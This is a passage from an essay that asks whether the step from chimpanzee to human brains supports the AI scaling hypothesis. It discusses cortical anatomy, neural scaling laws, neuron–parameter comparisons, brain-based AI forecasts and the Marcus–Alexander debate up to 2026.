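This finding is a stronger objection to counting neurons than to the idea of scaling. If Lancaster's ratio is right, a comparison based on neurons misses most of the growth in connections. But adding connections is also a way of scaling up, so a defender of scaling can reply that people had been counting the wrong thing.

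Other differences look more like changes of kind. Lourenço and Bacci (2017), in *Human-Specific Cortical Synaptic Connections and Their Plasticity*, describe synapses in the human cortex so powerful that a single signal from one excitatory neuron can make an inhibitory neuron fire. After bursts of activity, these synapses weaken for tens of minutes, which suggests a role in learning. However, the detailed comparison is with rodents, and the human tissue came from patients having brain surgery. Chimpanzees may have the same synapses, in which case the synapses would not help explain how humans differ from other apes.

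### Was there time for a redesign?

There is also good evidence of continuity. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), with Herculano-Houzel as senior author, found in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution* that the prefrontal region has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. However, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) reported in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* that the region's share of the cortex's grey matter is 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Both results could be correct, because the two groups drew the region's boundary differently, and the first counted cells while the second measured volume. An unchanged prefrontal share does not conflict with Bryant and colleagues' findings, since the largest differences they found were elsewhere.

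Lancaster's review adds that the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes, with the same types of cell in the same proportions. Most of the neuron types that scientists have proposed as uniquely human turned up in other animals on closer inspection. Lancaster infers that the human cortex grew mainly by adding copies of an existing module, a small column of neurons running through all the layers, and that it also gained new areas.

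Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain theorist, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the human brain grew too quickly for evolution to invent many new circuits, so evolution must have copied one that already worked. Humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, or about 250,000 generations at 25 years each, which is little time for a complicated new mechanism to evolve.

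Small changes in development can produce a larger brain. If every cell that produces neurons divided once more before it began producing them, the brain would have twice as many neurons. Lancaster calculates that the extra 8 billion neurons in the human cortex amount to almost 3 million an hour over the 112 days or so in which they form, and attributes them to a larger stock of dividing cells and a longer period of production. Franchini and Pollard discuss an experiment in which mice given the human version of a single stretch of DNA that regulates a growth gene grew larger brains than mice given the chimpanzee version.

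But if a small genetic change can alter the number of cells, a small change might also extend a nerve tract into a new area. Human ancestors had too little time to evolve a long series of major innovations, though they could have evolved one or two changes with large effects, comparable to those that made transformers gain more from size than recurrent networks do. If so, the extra neurons were useful partly because of the new wiring, and enlarging a chimpanzee's brain without it would have achieved less.

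Some defenders of scaling answer that modest rewiring is a normal part of getting bigger, since artificial networks also need small design changes as they grow. Very large ones train badly unless engineers adjust how the network keeps its internal signals within a workable range. These defenders may well be right, but their answer makes step 2 hard to test, because no discovery about anatomy could show that the design had changed if every change that accompanies growth counts as growth.

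Three species are too few to tell whether the wiring followed from growth. It probably did if tracts reach further in gorillas than in gibbons and the human pattern is what one would predict from brain size, but probably didn't if humans depart sharply from the trend. Bryant and colleagues are already extending their maps to other primates.

### A longer time to learn

Human brains also mature more slowly than chimpanzee brains. Miller, Duka and colleagues (2012), in *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution*, studied myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals along nerve fibres, in tissue from 20 chimpanzees and 33 humans of different ages. The tissue came from brain areas involved in touch, movement, vision and planning. In chimpanzees, the density of insulated fibres rose steadily and reached its adult level around sexual maturity. In humans, it rose more slowly during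 childhood and was still rising after late adolescence.

The evidence about synapses is less consistent. In *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques*, Liu, Somel and colleagues (2012) measured the activity of genes that neurons use to build and run synapses. In the prefrontal cortex, this activity peaked at about age five in humans but before age one in chimpanzees and macaques. The cerebellum showed no such delay. In *Synaptogenesis and development of pyramidal neuron dendritic morphology in the chimpanzee neocortex resembles humans*, Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2013) examined the synapses of young chimpanzees directly and found that they were densest between the ages of three and five, much as in human children. If they are right, much of the delay evolved before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and slow myelination is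 the better-supported difference between the two species.

Either way, slower development confounds the comparison on which step 3 depends. A common form of neural scaling law makes the reason easy to see:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants found by fitting the curve. Error falls when either N or D increases. If one network had three times as many parameters as another and had also trained on much more data, the parameters would not explain the whole improvement. Yet Believer does something close to crediting them with all of it when he cites "3x scale", because humans have both more neurons than chimpanzees and more years in which experience can shape them. No living primate has a human-sized brain and a chimpanzee's childhood, so no natural case separates the two effects.

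Defenders of scaling can fairly reply that longer learning resembles longer training, which the scaling hypothesis has always included. Evolution might have increased brain size and training time without changing the learning method. If so, slow development supports the analogy with AI, but the threefold difference in neurons is a poor measure of how much scaling the human brain needed. A better measure would have to convert years of childhood into training data, and there is no agreed way to do that. The result depends on how much of what a child sees and hears one counts.

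A slow childhood may also change the order in which brain circuits mature, not just how long they train. In Liu and colleagues' data, the delay affected the prefrontal cortex but not the cerebellum, which would have put different parts of the brain on different schedules. Circuits that are insulated late may stay easier to change after others have settled, and can then build on what the earlier ones have learned. Training an artificial network for longer does not by itself reproduce that order.

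## Neurons, parameters and Gary Marcus's case against scaling

Step 4 applies what happened in primate brains to artificial networks, which requires matching the parts of one to the parts of the other. A parameter is more like a synapse, the junction between two neurons, than a neuron, although people often compare a model's parameters with the brain's 86 billion neurons. The nearest equivalent to a neuron is one of the network's simple units, which multiplies the signals it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and sends on an output that depends on the total. A parameter therefore sets how strongly one unit affects another, much as a synapse does between neurons. GPT-3 had twice as many parameters as a person has neurons, but a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, almost 600 times GPT-3's parameter count.

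Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, treated a neuron's synapses as adjustable parameters. They trained a detailed computer simulation of a cortical neuron with the perceptron rule, an early method for training a single artificial unit, and the simulated neuron learned to sort patterns of input into two classes.

Parameters still match synapses only loosely. A synapse's effect depends on its own and its neighbours' recent activity, while a parameter normally keeps a fixed value after training. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does at a glance can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps a second and reuse the same parameters at each one. A network might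 therefore need fewer parameters than a brain needs synapses for the same job.

### How many units a neuron is worth

Neurons and artificial units are not a close match either. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London asked how large an artificial network must be to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron. They simulated a rat pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, and trained networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals arriving at its synapses. A single unit was enough for the simplest textbook model of a neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold. The realistic simulation took seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, whose response to a signal depends on activity at neighbouring synapses.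 Human neurons may be harder still, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size predict simulated human neurons less accurately than rat ones.

The figure of about a thousand units depends heavily on the kind of network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a network with slowly fading memory, which suits the way neurons work. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 parameters, where the earlier network had needed about 10 million. The simulated neuron had 1,278 inputs, so the number of parameters per input fell from nearly 8,000 to about six. The figure also depends on the precision required. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003, when researchers were predicting a neuron's average firing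 rate rather than the timing of each signal.

Neurons can be more complicated than artificial units without giving the brain different abilities. An ordinary artificial network did reproduce the simulated neuron, so such networks can imitate one, though it may take many units. Chimpanzee neurons are presumably complicated too, and if they are about as complicated as ours, converting both brains into artificial units leaves the ratio of their sizes unchanged. Networks of simple units can also process information somewhat as brains do. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* describes networks trained only to recognise speech. Their internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in squirrel monkeys' auditory cortex, and at most recording sites it did so better than a standard model based on sound frequencies. The work on single neurons therefore mainly changes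 the estimate of how large a brain-sized network would be, and provides little evidence about whether greater size brings greater ability.

### Three times the neurons, 8% less error

A more serious problem appears when one applies AI's own scaling laws to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error at predicting text falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.076, provided it has enough data. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and

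3^(−0.076) ≈ 0.92,

so tripling a model's parameters lowers its error by only about 8%. Halving the error would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. If brains gain from size as language models do, a threefold increase looks far too small to separate people from chimpanzees.

The inputs are open to question. Synapses correspond to parameters better than neurons do, and Lancaster's figures imply an eightfold increase in cortical connections, which would lower the error by 15%. The exponent may also be too small. Part of a model's error is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving this part out of the fit can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Doubling the exponent and using the eightfold figure gives a still modest drop of 27%, and only in the part of the error that a better model could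 remove.

The curve also may not apply at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of the range researchers have measured. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that scaling studies typically hold the network's design and training data constant. Applying the curve to chimpanzees and humans therefore assumes step 2.

Defenders of scaling can answer that average error is a poor measure of ability. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes, as an alternative to its own theory, the view that models learn common skills before rare ones, which would make error fall smoothly as skills accumulate. Much of a text is predictable from grammar and familiar phrases. Careful reasoning might improve the prediction of only a few words, so a model could learn to reason while its average error barely changed. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as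 GPT-2. The law predicts about 30% less error from that increase, and GPT-3 gained abilities such as three-digit arithmetic.

But a hundredfold increase is more than four triplings. For size to explain the human case, a single tripling must have crossed an unusually important threshold. Herculano-Houzel suggested something similar, and it may be true, but the scaling law can't be used to locate such thresholds. It is also unclear where they lie for the computation a model uses while answering. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, contrasts the impressive progress of language models with the poor returns in their scaling laws. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that poor returns might not matter if a $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query could not.

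The other way to reconcile the figures is to accept that size was only one cause, alongside culture, new wiring and a longer childhood. That removes the puzzle, but it also means step 3 is not a full explanation. I find this reading more natural because it doesn't require a threshold at just the right size.

### How much experience a brain gets

Brains also differ from language models in the ratio of size to experience. By the age of 30, a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds and has roughly 10^14 synapses, or 100,000 synapses for every second of life. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best language model when there are about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 10^14 parameters would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person would have to take in two million tokens every second to reach that total by 30.

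Children hear far fewer words than this. Estimates range from a few million to about 10 million a year, so a ten-year-old has heard at most about 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the ten-year-old has heard.

Counting what children see changes the result. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carried one byte a second, a four-year-old who had been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 10^14 bytes, roughly the size of Qwen3's training text. Much of this visual input is repetitive, though, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without it.

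A scaling law that includes both size and data shows why the balance matters. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, it is approximately

error = [(8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10^13 / D]^0.095,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a 30-year-old's brain, with each second counted as one token, the size term is about 0.9 and the data term is 54,000. The shortage of data matters so much more that a brain with a third as many synapses would have almost the same error. The difference is less than a thousandth of 1%, and it is only about 0.2% if each second counts as 1,000 tokens.

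The curve is unreliable this far outside the range in which it was fitted. But if brains did follow it, extra neurons would have been almost useless to our ancestors. So anyone who thinks those neurons made people intelligent must also think that brains learn differently from language models, which undermines "in the same way" in step 4.

Defenders have two reasonable replies. First, the Chinchilla rule describes how to train a model with the least compute, not the least data from which it can learn. Evolution faced other constraints, and a big brain with little experience may have worked better than a childhood lasting centuries. Second, brains may start with useful inherited structure. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, but enough to make some things easier to learn than others. This second reply explains how children learn from so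 little, but it gives the brain's design a larger role.

### Forecasts that start from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used quantities like these to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how many parameters a network would need to match a brain, how much training data and computation it would need, and when someone could afford to train it. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting odds as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

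Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of forecasting AI from the brain's computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so a brain's computation is no better a guide. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used this method in 1988, estimating that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second and forecasting strong AI in about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but strong AI did not follow.

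Defenders of Cotra's report replied that it was meant to give a rough upper limit on when AI would arrive. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to do it, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and doubted that brute force would work. He suspected that GPT's exact design, enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained with the methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. The upper limit depends on step 4, so it can't be used as evidence for that step.

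In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that Cotra's dates were too late, mainly because better algorithms had made training about 200% more efficient each year, rather than the 30% she assumed. Alexander also thinks no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. This supports Cotra's general approach, but not the brain comparison in particular. Keeping only the most plausible of the report's biological estimates barely changes its dates, and the model spans twelve orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error in the brain figure makes little difference. Some newer forecasts don't use a brain estimate. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that bases its computing requirement on the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete.

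### What Marcus and Alexander disagreed about

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of scaling. In their 2022 exchange, which is sometimes read as a debate about brains, Alexander makes almost all of the argument from brains. His *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) notes that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and gives 100 trillion for the brain while calling that answer "irresponsible". On these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better, which does not suggest that scaling had failed.

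Alexander then proposes that the brain starts out as a fairly uniform mass of neurons, whose regions specialise according to the inputs and outputs near them. When one region dies, another can often take over. Most readers use the same brain area for reading, although writing is too recent for a dedicated area to have evolved. If reasoning develops out of simpler pattern recognition in this way, a larger mass with more training could acquire abilities that nobody built in. Alexander thinks this fits the step from chimpanzees to humans and, like Hawkins, doubts that there was time for a fundamentally new design to evolve. He accepts that some structure is innate and is close to 50% confident in the overall picture.

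Brains can reassign regions, which is good evidence against a fixed module for every skill. It is weaker evidence for step 2, because a flexible brain can still depend on inherited wiring and learning rules, which might differ between chimpanzees and people.

In an earlier passage that Alexander quotes, Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind begins as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He argued that the test had every advantage in data and computation, yet GPT-2's knowledge was superficial and unreliable. His view of innate structure is a claim about what learning systems need, and it does not depend on how many neurons any animal has.

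Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* without addressing the argument about chimpanzees. He based his case on the failures of language models and on symbols, meaning explicit representations that a system can store, compare and combine by rule. He wanted language models to become one component of a larger system with a long-term memory for such representations. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, against Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80%, against Alexander's 34%. He also cited BIG-bench, a study with 442 authors that found that performance improved with scale on some tests but not on others.

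Alexander had compared GPT-3 with a five-year-old. The child answered 73% of Marcus's questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 63% correctly. Marcus was unimpressed by comparisons with human mistakes, because nobody builds AI to reproduce them. He could therefore be right or wrong about language models whether or not human intelligence came from a bigger primate brain.

### The predictions and the systems of 2026

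Progress since then has counted against forecasts that deep learning was about to hit a wall. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

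In September, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepted that the previous version looked like a "genuine advance". He also called it vindicating, because Astra solved the environments by writing itself compact symbolic descriptions of how they worked. He still wanted to know how robust this ability was and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he wrote mostly about the industry's finances, but also said that models remained unreliable and poor at following instructions. He conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. In December, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* (2026) that he had told a conference in Dubai that human-level general AI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack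 deep understanding.

Marcus was arguably right that symbols are useful, but that does not show that engineers must add them. Alexander predicted that AI would not need people to build in symbolic systems deliberately, and if Astra learned to write its descriptions through training, that supports his prediction. Marcus complains, with reason, that OpenAI has disclosed little about how the system works.

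The results offer much less support for the brain analogy. Current systems have grown, but they have also improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, more time to reason before answering, and software tools. The two November scores differ by almost 30 percentage points because of the setup around the model, not its size. The September scores, 63% and 99%, were even further apart. An increase that comes from better tools or longer reasoning is not much like a primate lineage gaining more neurons.

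Marcus named a test that would isolate the effect of size. In 2022 he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Companies have little reason to build that model, since adding other improvements gives them a better product. The success of the systems they sell therefore doesn't show how capable size alone would have made them.
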